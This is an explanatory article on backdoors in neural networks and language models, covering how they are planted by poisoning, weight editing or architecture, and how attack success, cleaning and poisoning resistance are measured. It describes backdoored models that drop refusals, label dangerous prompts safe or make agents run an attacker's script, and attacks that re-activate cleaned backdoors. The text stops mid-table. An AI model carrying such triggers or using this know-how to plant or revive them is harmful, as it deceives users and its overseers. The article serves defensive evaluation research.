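# Comparing the backdoor security of neural networks: what can be measured and why no standard exists

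## What is a backdoor, and what would make one network more secure than another?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training sets those values: a program runs examples through the network, measures the errors and nudges the weights to reduce them. Nobody writes the finished behaviour down as rules, and nobody can easily read it back out of the weights, so a network can behave in ways its owner has no idea about. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a network shows when its input contains a particular feature and otherwise does not. That feature is the trigger, and whatever the attacker wants the network to do in its presence is the target behaviour. Some authors write "trojan" for backdoor. (Ordinary training can leave similar weaknesses with no attacker involved, which the literature calls natural backdoors.)

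Few people who use a neural network trained it from scratch. They download one, pay someone to train one, or fine-tune a general model, which means adapting it with a little further training. They can look up which of two networks is more accurate, but not which is more secure against backdoors. No agreed test exists, and "more secure" has several meanings, so one network can be more secure in one sense and less secure in another.

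The standard image example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced the attack. The researchers trained a detector to distinguish US stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They added pictures of stop signs with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note to the training data and labelled them as speed limits. They made three versions, using stickers of a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. The three detectors averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% accuracy on ordinary images, against 90.0% for a normally trained detector, but classified stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the time. The researchers then put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. With the bomb sticker, however, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit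 signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a buyer who checked each type of sign separately might have noticed.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example for language models. A small model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima. If the same question begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with Quito.

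A trigger can be ordinary language. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released roughly 800 backdoored language models for testing defences. The models' triggers include the word "pls", a youthful style of phrasing, and any mention of one famous businessman. Models with the last trigger answer a neutral question about the man's factories by disparaging him, though a reader would see nothing in the prompt that looks like a trigger. When triggered, other models stop refusing harmful requests, become hostile, or label dangerous prompts as safe.

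### How a backdoor gets in

The most studied way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which the attacker adds examples to the training set but doesn't control the training itself. Language models learn from text on the public web, where anyone can post, and companies often buy the smaller datasets for fine-tuning from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned examples have false labels, like the stop signs above. Clean-label attacks keep the labels correct, which makes the poisoning harder to spot for a person checking the data.

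A model can be trained on poisoned data without ending up with a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a trigger that makes a model write gibberish, in models from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They measured the effect during and at the end of pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested 250 documents carrying a different backdoor, meant for AI agents. After the later stages of training, the trigger worked on 0% of prompts at every model size tested, from 600 million to 4 billion weights.

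An attacker with access to the training process can tamper with the training program so that it produces a backdoored network from a clean dataset. An attacker can also skip training and edit the weights of a finished network. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Hong, Carlini and Kurakin did this by hand on image classifiers, strengthening a path from the trigger to the attacker's chosen answer. Their backdoors worked on at least 96% of triggered images and reduced accuracy by about three points at most. Lack of skill is no longer much of a barrier to this kind of attack. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* that researchers had AI agents do such editing for under $30 per backdoor.

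The architecture, meaning the layout of layers and connections, can hold a backdoor too. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) added a connection that carries the raw image past the early layers to a component that reacts to a small checkerboard trigger. They then compared this backdoor with a data-poisoned one and a handcrafted one. All three worked when the user ran the network as delivered. When the user fine-tuned a classifier of German traffic signs on Belgian ones, the data-poisoned backdoor faded slowly, the handcrafted one disappeared after one pass through the new data, and the architectural one remained. Only the architectural backdoor survived when the user discarded the weights and retrained the network on photographs of faces, and the trigger still cut accuracy by a factor of about eight.

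The handcrafted result is a little surprising, because Hong and colleagues designed their method to resist fine-tuning. How long a backdoor lasts seems to depend a good deal on who builds it and what the user then does with the network.

### The basic measurements, and who can see what

Three numbers recur in almost every experiment. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples the attacker has altered. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, write it as

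$$\epsilon = \frac{M}{N}$$

for *M* altered examples out of *N*, so 500 altered images in a set of 50,000 make a rate of 1%. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the number of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears, divided by the number of triggered inputs tried. Clean accuracy is the model's ordinary performance on inputs without the trigger. In Khilar's models a working backdoor has an ASR near 1.00 and leaves clean accuracy where it was, at about 0.88. An attacker wants both numbers high, since an owner would notice a model that had become bad at its job. Computing an ASR requires the trigger, which is the root of several of its limits.

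These numbers mean little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker and the defender can see, change and want. Gu and colleagues assume that the attacker runs the whole training process. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) assumes that training runs in a trusted environment and that the attacker controls only part of the data. A pipeline that holds up well against poisoned data may have no protection against an attacker who runs the training.

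Researchers call access to a network white-box if it is full, black-box if it is limited to sending inputs and looking at outputs, and gray-box if it falls in between. Abad and colleagues apply these terms to both attackers and defenders, whereas the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025), uses them for what the attacker knows.

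Papers define these access labels differently, and the same label can cover quite different detection tasks. Hughes and colleagues give their defender the weights and a description of the behaviour of concern, but no training data and no clean model for comparison. They call this white-box access to the weights, but under the definitions of Abad and colleagues it is gray-box, because the defender lacks the training data. Khilar's auditor also has the weights, plus the original model from which the suspect came and a handful of clean fine-tuned versions of that original. These extra models are a large advantage that a reader could not infer from the term "white-box".

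### Three meanings of "more secure"

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov write training as a function, which helps to keep the meanings apart. A training procedure $\mathcal{M}$ takes a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and some settings $\lambda$, such as how fast the weights change, and produces a model:

$$\theta = \mathcal{M}(\mathcal{D}, \lambda)$$

Presence, meaning whether a given finished model contains a backdoor, is a property of $\theta$. Susceptibility, meaning how easily a backdoor takes hold when someone tries to plant one, is a property of $\mathcal{M}$ and $\lambda$. It concerns how far an attacker would have to change $\mathcal{D}$ before the resulting $\theta$ had a backdoor in it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov raised resistance to several attacks three- to fivefold by changing only the settings, with a small loss of accuracy. An architecture's susceptibility therefore depends on how someone trains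 it. When a user fine-tunes a downloaded model, that model is the starting point of the training procedure and therefore part of it.

Whether a network contains a backdoor is usually a yes-or-no question, but the answer can depend on when the network is tested. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes an attack called BadBone, whose trigger succeeded on 0.10% of images in the model as downloaded, the same rate as for a clean model. After the user adapted the model to a new task with a lightweight method called prompt learning, the trigger succeeded on about 99%. Tests of the downloaded model and the deployed system could therefore lead to opposite conclusions that are both accurate.

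Networks can also differ in how much harm their backdoors do. A backdoor does nothing until a trigger arrives, so the harm depends on who can supply one. Someone who wants to use "Quartz ledger:" has to know the phrase and get it into the prompt. If the trigger is a sticker on a stop sign, anyone at the roadside who knows about it can use it. The backdoor about the businessman needs no attacker after training, because ordinary users trigger it whenever they ask about him. Phrases the attacker didn't intend as triggers can also activate a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to respond to phrases referring to Joe Biden and found that the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also worked, with success rates of up to 97%.

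At the other extreme, only one party can produce the trigger. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) gives a formal definition from Goldwasser and colleagues, in which the attacker plants the backdoor and receives a secret key along with the network. An activation procedure uses the key to alter any ordinary input slightly so that the network's answer changes. Someone who sees one altered input does not learn the key from it.

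A comparison should also count only the harm that a backdoor adds to what an attacker could do without it. Many normal networks give wrong answers when someone adds a carefully computed pattern to the input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that a backdoor with a trigger as large as such a pattern is pointless, since the attacker could get the same result without interfering in training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) includes a similar idea in its definition, where $\delta_1$ measures what the holder of the backdoor can achieve, $\delta_0$ limits what anyone else can achieve, and the backdoor is meaningful only if $\delta_1/\delta_0$ exceeds 1.

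Finally, backdoors differ in how easily people notice their effects. A user will notice gibberish the first time it appears, but probably not a few unsafe lines in a long program. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes a security researcher who needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make a model write code that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. Even a backdoor with a low success rate can do damage in a self-driving car or a credit decision, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out.

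A rough way to put these pieces together, for one particular backdoor, is

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{presence}) \times P(\text{use} \mid \text{presence}) \times \text{harm}$$

where the middle term is the probability that someone triggers the backdoor, given that it is there, and harm is the expected damage if they do. Susceptibility enters through the first term, because the probability of presence is the probability that somebody tries to plant the backdoor multiplied by the probability that the attempt succeeds. An easily poisoned pipeline that no attacker can reach may carry very little risk.

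Nobody has good numbers for all of the formula's terms, so it is useful mainly for identifying which quantity an experiment has measured. In 2023 Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov knew of no public case of a backdoor attack on a model in production. NIST lists three real poisoning incidents (Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal), but in all of them attackers fed bad examples to a system that kept learning after release, and NIST mentions no hidden trigger. We can infer very little from this record about how often downloaded models contain backdoors. NIST also declines to set an acceptable level of risk, calling it "highly contextual".

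### Two downloads compared

For each backdoored model they released, Hughes and colleagues also trained a clean control on the same data without the poisoned examples. Suppose a user downloads the clean control built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B with the backdoor about the businessman, which fires in 63% of the answers that discuss him. The Llama model is plainly better on presence, meaning whether a model contains a backdoor.

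Now suppose the user plans to fine-tune the model they choose on text from the web, and an attacker has poisoned some of that text so that a trigger switches off the model's refusals. In experiments by Hughes and colleagues, the strongest backdoor of this kind reached an ASR of 82% on Llama-3.1-8B and 22% on Qwen3-4B. Without the trigger, the same two models complied with 23% and 13% of harmful requests, so the trigger added 59 points for Llama and 9 for Qwen. The Qwen download is therefore less susceptible to this attack, assuming that both downloads respond to a second round of fine-tuning much as their base models did to the first.

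| | Clean Llama-3.1-8B | Backdoored Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a planted backdoor | No | Yes |
| ASR of a new refusal backdoor on the base model | 82% | 22% |

The Llama download is the better choice for a user who will run the model unmodified. A user who must fine-tune on untrusted data has to weigh an existing backdoor against a higher chance of acquiring a new one. How much each matters depends on the harm it could do in the user's application. Hostile remarks about one businessman, for example, matter a great deal in a tool that summarises the news but hardly at all in one that completes spreadsheets.

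Even the susceptibility row applies only to the attack listed there. For a backdoor that makes the model label harmful prompts as safe, Hughes and colleagues measured 15% on the Llama model and 100% on the Qwen model, which reverses the order in that row. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which covers eighteen models of several designs, warns that its results depend on the procedures used and should not be taken to show that a whole architecture is immune or susceptible.

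### Why an accuracy test does not help

The user in this example had an accurate label for each download, which real users lack. Without accurate labels, the obvious approach is to test the models the way people already test them for quality.

Gu and colleagues built their threat model around that test. The user keeps back a set of examples $D_{valid}$ that the trainer never sees and accepts the network $F$ only if its accuracy reaches some target $a^*$:

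$$\mathcal{A}(F, D_{valid}) \geq a^*$$

The attacker needs a network that passes this check but still misbehaves on triggered inputs, and making one turned out to be easy. On handwritten digits, a network backdoored to read each triggered digit as the next one up had an average error of 0.48% on ordinary images, compared with 0.50% for the clean network, so a buyer choosing by accuracy would have picked the backdoored one.

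A bigger test set would not have changed this. Testers can estimate accuracy on a known kind of input as precisely as they like by adding more inputs of that kind. With 10,000 test images, the standard error is at most half a percentage point. But the digit backdoor responded to bright pixels in the bottom right corner, and Gu and colleagues had checked that this corner is always dark in the ordinary images. A tester could have tried every image in the collection without triggering the backdoor. Souly and colleagues likewise note that typical evaluations of language models can miss behaviour that appears only under very specific conditions.

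So the tester would have to guess. Khilar's main model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words and word fragments), and "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, so there are about $5.8 \times 10^{18}$ sequences of that length. Trying them all at a million per second would take about 185,000 years, and the tester would still need to recognise the target behaviour when it appeared. That figure somewhat overstates the difficulty, because many attackers will prefer phrases made of real words and access to the weights can narrow the search. It also leaves out triggers that are not fixed phrases, such as a writing style or a topic.

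Two models' accuracy scores are comparable because both models answer the same questions. Backdoors are harder to compare because only the attacker knows the trigger that activates a model's backdoor, and the trigger may differ between models or not exist. An evaluator can instead plant the same backdoor in both models and test them with the same known trigger. This measures how susceptible each model is to that backdoor, but it does not measure whether either model already contained a backdoor when it was downloaded.

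## What does attack success rate show, and what does it miss?

An evaluator who plants a backdoor knows its trigger, so they can measure its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that produce the target behaviour. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez et al., 2026) trained four language models to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained the made-up word "BadMagic". Measured by ASR, GPT-2 was the least secure, at 95.2%, and TinyLlama the most secure, at 85.7%.

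### The controls an ASR needs

That ranking changes once the same kind of request is tried without the trigger. Makhlouf and colleagues report how often each model refused in that case, which gives the share of requests it failed to refuse anyway:

| Model | Failed to refuse, with trigger (ASR) | Failed to refuse, without trigger | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 95.2% | 21.1% | 74.1 |
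| LLaMA2-7B | 89.5% | 15.8% | 73.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 89.1% | 21.1% | 68.0 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 85.7% | 1.3% | 84.4 |

TinyLlama has the lowest attack success rate, but the trigger changed its behaviour the most. A fifth of GPT-2's requests would have succeeded without the trigger.

An evaluator also needs to run the triggered inputs through a model without a backdoor. A large patch can hide part of an image and cause errors in any classifier, and a strange word can cause errors in any language model. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) computes the ASR of the backdoored model and of a matching clean model on the same triggered samples, and treats the difference as the backdoor's effect.

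*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* uses both controls. Its models are agents that write terminal commands, and the target behaviour is a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. Some models are triggered by ten rare characters, others by any folder path containing "anthropic". As a control for the rare characters, the researchers replaced them with a harmless identifier and kept the rest of the prompt the same. The poisoned models then wrote the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples, and clean models never wrote it, with or without a trigger. Because these rates are so low, even an ASR of 2% is good evidence of a backdoor.

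Neither control shows how precise the trigger is. Souly and colleagues measured this with near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally when an input contains a similar but wrong trigger. Near-trigger accuracy stayed high for their test backdoor, which switched a model's output from English to German. The backdoor for Joe Biden's name described earlier would score low because it also fired for Donald Trump and Barack Obama.

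For image models, *BELT* (2023) defines a related quantity called exclusivity, which runs from 0 to 1 and is near 1 when only the exact trigger works. A value near 0 means that altered versions may work too, up to a chosen limit on how much they differ from the original. An attacker may not want the highest exclusivity, because the trigger would then fail after a slight change. A sticker on a stop sign, for example, has to work from several distances and in poor light.

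The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a wrong trigger. In the largest agent with the folder-path trigger, the backdoor fired for 92.0% of prompts with paths that never appeared in the poisoned text and 92.2% of prompts with paths that did. Both figures are from the first training stage after pretraining. An evaluator who counted the new paths as wrong triggers would call the backdoor very imprecise. The researchers counted the whole family of paths as the trigger, which fits how an attacker would use it.

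### Unknown triggers and perfect scores

A person testing a downloaded model doesn't know the trigger, so they cannot compute its attack success rate. They can test a guessed trigger, but the result is the success rate of that guess.

Suppose a tester adds one suspicious phrase to 300 varied prompts and sees no bad behaviour. If the phrase triggers bad behaviour with probability $p$ on each prompt, independently, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^{300}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 0.01. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the phrase triggers bad behaviour less than about 1% of the time on prompts like these, but the result gives no limit for any other phrase.

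A rate of 1% can still matter a great deal. Over 32 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.99^{32} \approx 27.5\%$$

and a million triggered queries would produce about 10,000 activations. A score of 0 out of 300 cannot rule out a backdoor only slightly weaker than that.

ASR often saturates near 100%. Makhlouf and colleagues explain that the trigger almost never occurs in ordinary data, so no clean examples contradict the link between trigger and target behaviour. A direct shortcut from the trigger to that behaviour is the easiest way to reduce error on the poisoned examples, and training reliably produces this shortcut when there are enough of them.

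This makes ASR a poor way to compare architectures under heavy poisoning. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, planted four kinds of backdoor in image classifiers by poisoning 5% of the training set. The average ASR was 99.09% for ResNet-18, 99.38% for the larger ResNet-50 and 96.32% for DenseNet-161. Most of DenseNet's small advantage came from a single attack, which had an ASR of 86.75% on that model. To find out whether one architecture resists backdoors better, an evaluator has to poison fewer training examples until attacks begin to fail, as in the poison-count experiments of the next section.

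Backdoors with the same near-perfect ASR can also differ in how long they last. Souly and colleagues planted the language-switching backdoor using three mixtures of poisoned and clean data, trained until ASR was about 100%, then continued training on clean data only. The three backdoors faded at different speeds. One backdoor's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps, so their ranking depended on when ASR was measured. With only three mixtures, they drew no conclusion about the cause.

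### Who decides that an attack succeeded?

For an image classifier, success means that the output matches the attacker's chosen label. For a language model, researchers have to write a rule for what counts as success, and the rule affects the score. Souly and colleagues used a different rule for each backdoor. For gibberish, they counted an attack as successful if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, rose by more than 50. For the German backdoor, they counted outputs that changed language, and for harmful requests, they used the model GPT-4o to judge whether the answer complied. Makhlouf and colleagues counted anything other than a refusal, so even a rambling, useless answer from GPT-2 would count. Two backdoors that both score 89% under different rules are therefore not necessarily equally effective.

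The agent experiments used a text-matching program to count successful attacks. An output counted if it contained the download command, the attacker's address and the instruction to run the result, regardless of any options in between. The researchers then had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, check a sample of the matches. It judged that 98.5% of the commands from the folder-path models and 93.7% of those from the rare-character models would work as written, so there were few false positives. But it saw only outputs that had already matched, so it could not find attacks the program had missed. An agent that fetched the script with a different tool and ran it in a second step would have counted as a failure, so the true success rate could be somewhat higher than the published one.

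Sampling makes a larger difference. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so one prompt can produce the malicious command on one run and a harmless command on the next. The researchers ran each prompt 32 times and reported two scores. Pass@1 is the share of all runs that contain the malicious command. Pass@32 is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 32 runs contains it. These are the results for the largest agent, with 4 billion weights, after all its training and with 0.1% of its pretraining text poisoned:

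| Trigger | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Folder path | 50.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare characters | 1.8% | 10.5% |

Comparing one paper's Pass@1 with another's Pass@32 would be meaningless, and readers can't convert one into the other. If every run succeeded independently with probability 1.8%, Pass@32 would be $1 - 0.982^{32}$, or about 44%. The measured Pass@32 is only 10.5% because the successes cluster on certain prompts, while most prompts never trigger the backdoor in 32 tries.

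*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* defends Pass@32 on the grounds that a deployed agent meets the trigger over many turns and users, and the attacker needs only one success. That is a reasonable view of the threat, but Pass@32 doesn't quite measure it, because many users would send many different prompts rather than repeat one. At a Pass@1 of 1.8%, running 32 different prompts once each would give the attacker about a 44% chance of at least one success. For the rare characters, Pass@32 therefore understates the risk in the situation it is meant to represent, even though it looks more alarming than Pass@1.

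Scores also vary between training runs. The researchers trained each poisoned model three times from different random starting points. With the folder-path trigger, Pass@32 for the 1.7-billion-weight agent ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across the three runs. Someone who trained one model of each kind and compared their scores could easily mistake this random variation for a difference in security.

### Comparing a model before and after cleaning

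The owner of a suspect model can try to remove a backdoor without retraining from scratch, for instance by fine-tuning on clean data or by pruning, which means deleting parts of the network that seem to serve the backdoor. A good method reduces the ASR and leaves the model useful. TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, combined these two aims in a score called Fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

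For language models, the programme replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

Suppose a classifier starts with an ASR of 95% and an accuracy of 90%. One method reduces the ASR to 5% and the accuracy to 81%, so its Fidelity is $(90/95) \times (81/90) \approx 0.853$. A second method leaves accuracy at 90% but reduces the ASR only to 14%, so its Fidelity is $(81/95) \times 1$, which is also 0.853. The score doesn't distinguish the two resulting models, although the trigger is almost three times as likely to work on the second. An owner who cares mainly about security should prefer the first model, and one who expects few attacks might prefer the second.

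Fidelity is also unreliable for weak backdoors, because it divides by the starting ASR. If a trigger works on 20 of 1,000 prompts before cleaning and on 15 afterwards, the first factor is 0.25, though a change of that size could easily be chance. (Whether detectors can find such weak backdoors is a matter for the section on clean scans.)

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) uses an alternative score, the Defense Efficacy Rate, which usually takes the drop in ASR, subtracts the drop in accuracy, adds 1 and halves the result. Both methods in the example score 0.905, so it does not separate them either. Its scale is also easy to misread. A method that does nothing scores 0.5, while one that wrecks the classifier, taking the ASR to 0% and accuracy from 90% to 10%, scores 0.575. The same two methods would have Fidelity scores of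 0 and 0.11. Both scores rank wrecking the classifier above leaving it alone, but the Fidelity figures are low enough to be recognizable as failures.

Both scores use overall accuracy, which can hide serious damage to individual classes. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, applied a cleaning method called D3 to a backdoored classifier with 100 classes. The ASR fell to 0.05% and overall accuracy rose by 0.72 points, so Fidelity would be just above 1. Yet the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points of accuracy in each of three repetitions. With 100 equally common classes, a 25-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.25 points, and small gains in other classes can cancel it. Song and colleagues propose reporting the largest loss in any class and a summary of the other large losses. They found that the damaged classes varied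 with the cleaning method and were not always the attacker's target, so checking one class isn't enough.

### Does a low ASR mean that the backdoor is gone?

The "after" ASR in these scores is measured using the original trigger. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, suspected that cleaning often stops this trigger from working without removing the underlying backdoor. They developed the Backdoor Existence Coefficient to measure how much of the backdoor remains.

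To compute it, they first find the neurons in the backdoored model whose activity is most closely tied to the trigger. They then run triggered inputs through the backdoored model *A*, the cleaned model *D* and a clean model *C* that never had the backdoor, and record the activity of those neurons in each. At every layer they calculate how similar the pattern of activity in *D* is to that in *A*, written $S_{D,A}$, and do the same for *C*. Finally they rescale the similarities and average them over the *N* layers:

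$$\text{BEC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A} - S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A} - S^{(l)}_{C,A}}$$

The backdoored model scores 1 and the clean model scores 0. Suppose that at one layer the clean model's similarity to the backdoored model is 0.4 and the cleaned model's is 0.85. Since the backdoored model's similarity to itself is 1, that layer contributes $(0.85 - 0.4)/(1 - 0.4) = 0.75$. The calculation requires the original backdoored model, a clean model and the true trigger, so researchers can use it, but someone who has only a suspicious downloaded model cannot.

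Coefficients stayed well above zero in models whose attack success rate (ASR) had fallen to nearly zero. The FST method reduced the average ASR over seven attacks to 2.40% but left a notably high coefficient, perhaps because it resets the network's final layer and changes the earlier layers much less.

Similar neural activity does not prove that an attacker can still use the backdoor, so Zhu, Liang and Wu tried to reactivate it. They searched for a faint pattern to add to the original trigger, changing each pixel by at most 5% of its range. With full access to the weights, they raised the average ASR of the FST models from 2.40% to 96.49%. For SAU, another leading method, it rose from 2.09% to 91.48%. An attacker who could only send queries and see the returned scores reached 55.27% on FST and 43.23% on SAU.

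These figures look devastating for the cleaning methods, but faint patterns of this kind can fool ordinary networks too. Zhu, Liang and Wu ran the same attack on clean models, and their results put the headline numbers in a different light:

| Network and image set | Full access: never backdoored | Full access: backdoored, then cleaned | Queries only: never backdoored | Queries only: backdoored, then cleaned |
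|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% | 57.0% | 59.9% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% | 14.0% | 40.8% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.3% | 67.1% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% | 43.6% | 51.0% |
| Average | 61.7% | 79.3% | 41.4% | 53.4% |

The figures for FST and SAU come from the setting in the first row, where the leftover backdoor adds about 9 points with full access and 3 with queries only. On Tiny ImageNet, it adds 31 and 27 points, respectively. Cleaned models are more vulnerable than models that never had a backdoor, as Zhu, Liang and Wu concluded, but much of the recovery in attack success is unrelated to the backdoor.

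Min and colleagues found stronger evidence by retraining cleaned models for five passes over 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger. The average ASR returned to roughly 82% for models cleaned with ANP and 85% for those cleaned with FST, two leading methods. The ASR of clean models stayed low after the same retraining. Two models with an ASR near 2% can therefore respond very differently to a little poisoned data, which matters to any user who plans to fine-tune.

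They also built an attack that needs only queries to the model. The first version also fooled clean models, so they added a penalty to discourage this. The revised attack raised the ASR of backdoored models that had been cleaned by 66 percentage points on average, and it had little effect on clean models.

Defenders can remove a backdoor thoroughly, at least when they know the trigger. When Min and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on images with the real trigger and correct labels, the average ASR on ResNet-18 was 1.34%, and retraining on poisoned images raised it only to 2.22%. The usual methods leave a model too close to its backdoored original, as the team showed by blending the weights of each cleaned model with those of the original. Models cleaned by the usual methods regained more than 20% ASR once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the blend, while those cleaned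 with the real trigger stayed safe until that share passed 80%.

Min and colleagues turned this into a method called Path-Aware Minimization, which pushes the weights further from the backdoored model and uses an estimate of the trigger in place of the real one. After retraining, ASR was 4.55% in the same ResNet-18 setting and 7.48% on Tiny ImageNet.

Later studies find that leftover backdoors are common but differ on how well newer methods remove them. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeated the retraining attack on three leading methods. ASR rose above 80% in most cases, while clean models again resisted the attack. They argue that Path-Aware Minimization will work poorly when it cannot estimate the trigger well. Their own method trains the model on artificial examples that more closely resemble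 the backdoor's features, and they report near-complete removal and a low ASR even after trying to re-activate the backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports more modest results for another new method, which kept the re-activated ASR below 50% in half of the cases tested.

The problem extends beyond image classifiers. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tests LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. After cleaning with either of two pruning methods, training the model on as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high ASR. The ASR rose much more slowly after cleaning with a new method, OrthoPurify. The experiment compared these three cleaned models with an uncleaned one, but not with a model that had never been backdoored. The recovery after 50 examples may therefore be partly the old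 backdoor returning and partly the model learning a new one, which any model could do if 50 examples are enough.

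## How much poisoned data does it take to plant a backdoor?

Almost any attack succeeds if enough of the training data is poisoned, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measure the smallest amount of poisoned data an attack needs to succeed. Every poisoning attack requires control of some of the data, whatever its trigger and target behaviour, so the measure applies to all of them. It also reflects the attacker's effort, since someone who posts poisoned images has to create accounts and get past moderators. Their method, Mithridates, is the most direct proposal so far for a universal measure of backdoor resistance.

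### The resistance point

The evaluator chooses a backdoor, plants it in a share $p$ of the training examples, trains a model and measures its ASR, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call backdoor accuracy. Repeating this for many values of $p$ produces a poisoning curve. It starts slightly above zero, because even a clean model sometimes outputs the attacker's label by mistake. Once the model has enough poisoned examples to learn from, the curve rises steeply and then levels off.

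Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov define the resistance point as the rate at which the curve stops steepening and begins to flatten. In practice they use the rate $p^\circ$ at which backdoor accuracy $A$ is about halfway between its lowest and highest values:

$$A(p^\circ) \approx \frac{A_{\min} + A_{\max}}{2}$$

If a clean model gave the attacker's label to 10% of triggered images and a fully poisoned one to 100%, the resistance point would be the poisoning rate that produced 55%. This definition is also more robust than using the point where the curve begins to flatten, because plotting the poisoning rate on a logarithmic scale can shift that point but not the halfway point.

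A poisoning curve describes one backdoor, and a defender doesn't know which one an attacker will choose. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore use an artificial backdoor, the primitive sub-task, which is meant to be easier to learn than any realistic one. A program overwrites 5% of each poisoned input with a fixed pattern of random noise and gives all of these inputs the same label. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the noise replaces about 154 of them.

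They stop at 5% because patches covering 2% to 10% of an image can already fool unpoisoned networks, which makes a backdoor with a larger trigger pointless, as described earlier. A realistic backdoor should have a smaller or more complicated trigger, need more poison and therefore have a higher resistance point than the sub-task. The sub-task's resistance point would then be a lower bound for all of them. (The evaluator has to check that an unpoisoned model doesn't already connect the noise with the chosen label, which can happen by accident.)

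For a CIFAR-10 classifier with ordinary training settings, the resistance point was 0.006%, or 3 images.

### Searching for more resistant settings

Developers routinely try many training settings to find the most accurate model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add resistance as a second goal, in four steps:

1. They search for accurate settings in the usual way, training 99 models.
2. They measure the resistance point under the best of these settings, training 27 models at poisoning rates from 0.001% to 1%.
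3. They poison the data at twice that resistance point and train 360 more models, looking for settings that keep the model accurate but prevent it from learning the sub-task.
4. They measure the resistance point again under the new settings.

The doubled poisoning rate in step 3 is a compromise. No model learns the sub-task if the rate is too low, which leaves the search with nothing to compare, but if the rate is far too high, only settings that ruin the model's accuracy can stop it from learning the sub-task.

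Step 3 usually produces a range of options, from accurate but easily poisoned to resistant but inaccurate. An engineer can choose among them by maximising

$$\alpha A_{\text{main}} - (1-\alpha) A_{\text{sub-task}}$$

where $\alpha$ expresses how much accuracy they will give up. Someone who would accept a loss of 3 points to reduce the sub-task's success from 100% to zero should set $\alpha$ to $100/103$, or about 0.97.

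The search covered familiar settings, such as the learning rate (how far the weights move at each update) and the batch size (how many examples go into each update). It also covered simple ways to stop a model from fitting every example exactly, such as adding errors to the labels. These are the results, with the resistance points also converted into numbers of examples:

| Training set | Size | Resistance point, before → after | In examples | Accuracy lost |
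|---|---|---|---|---|
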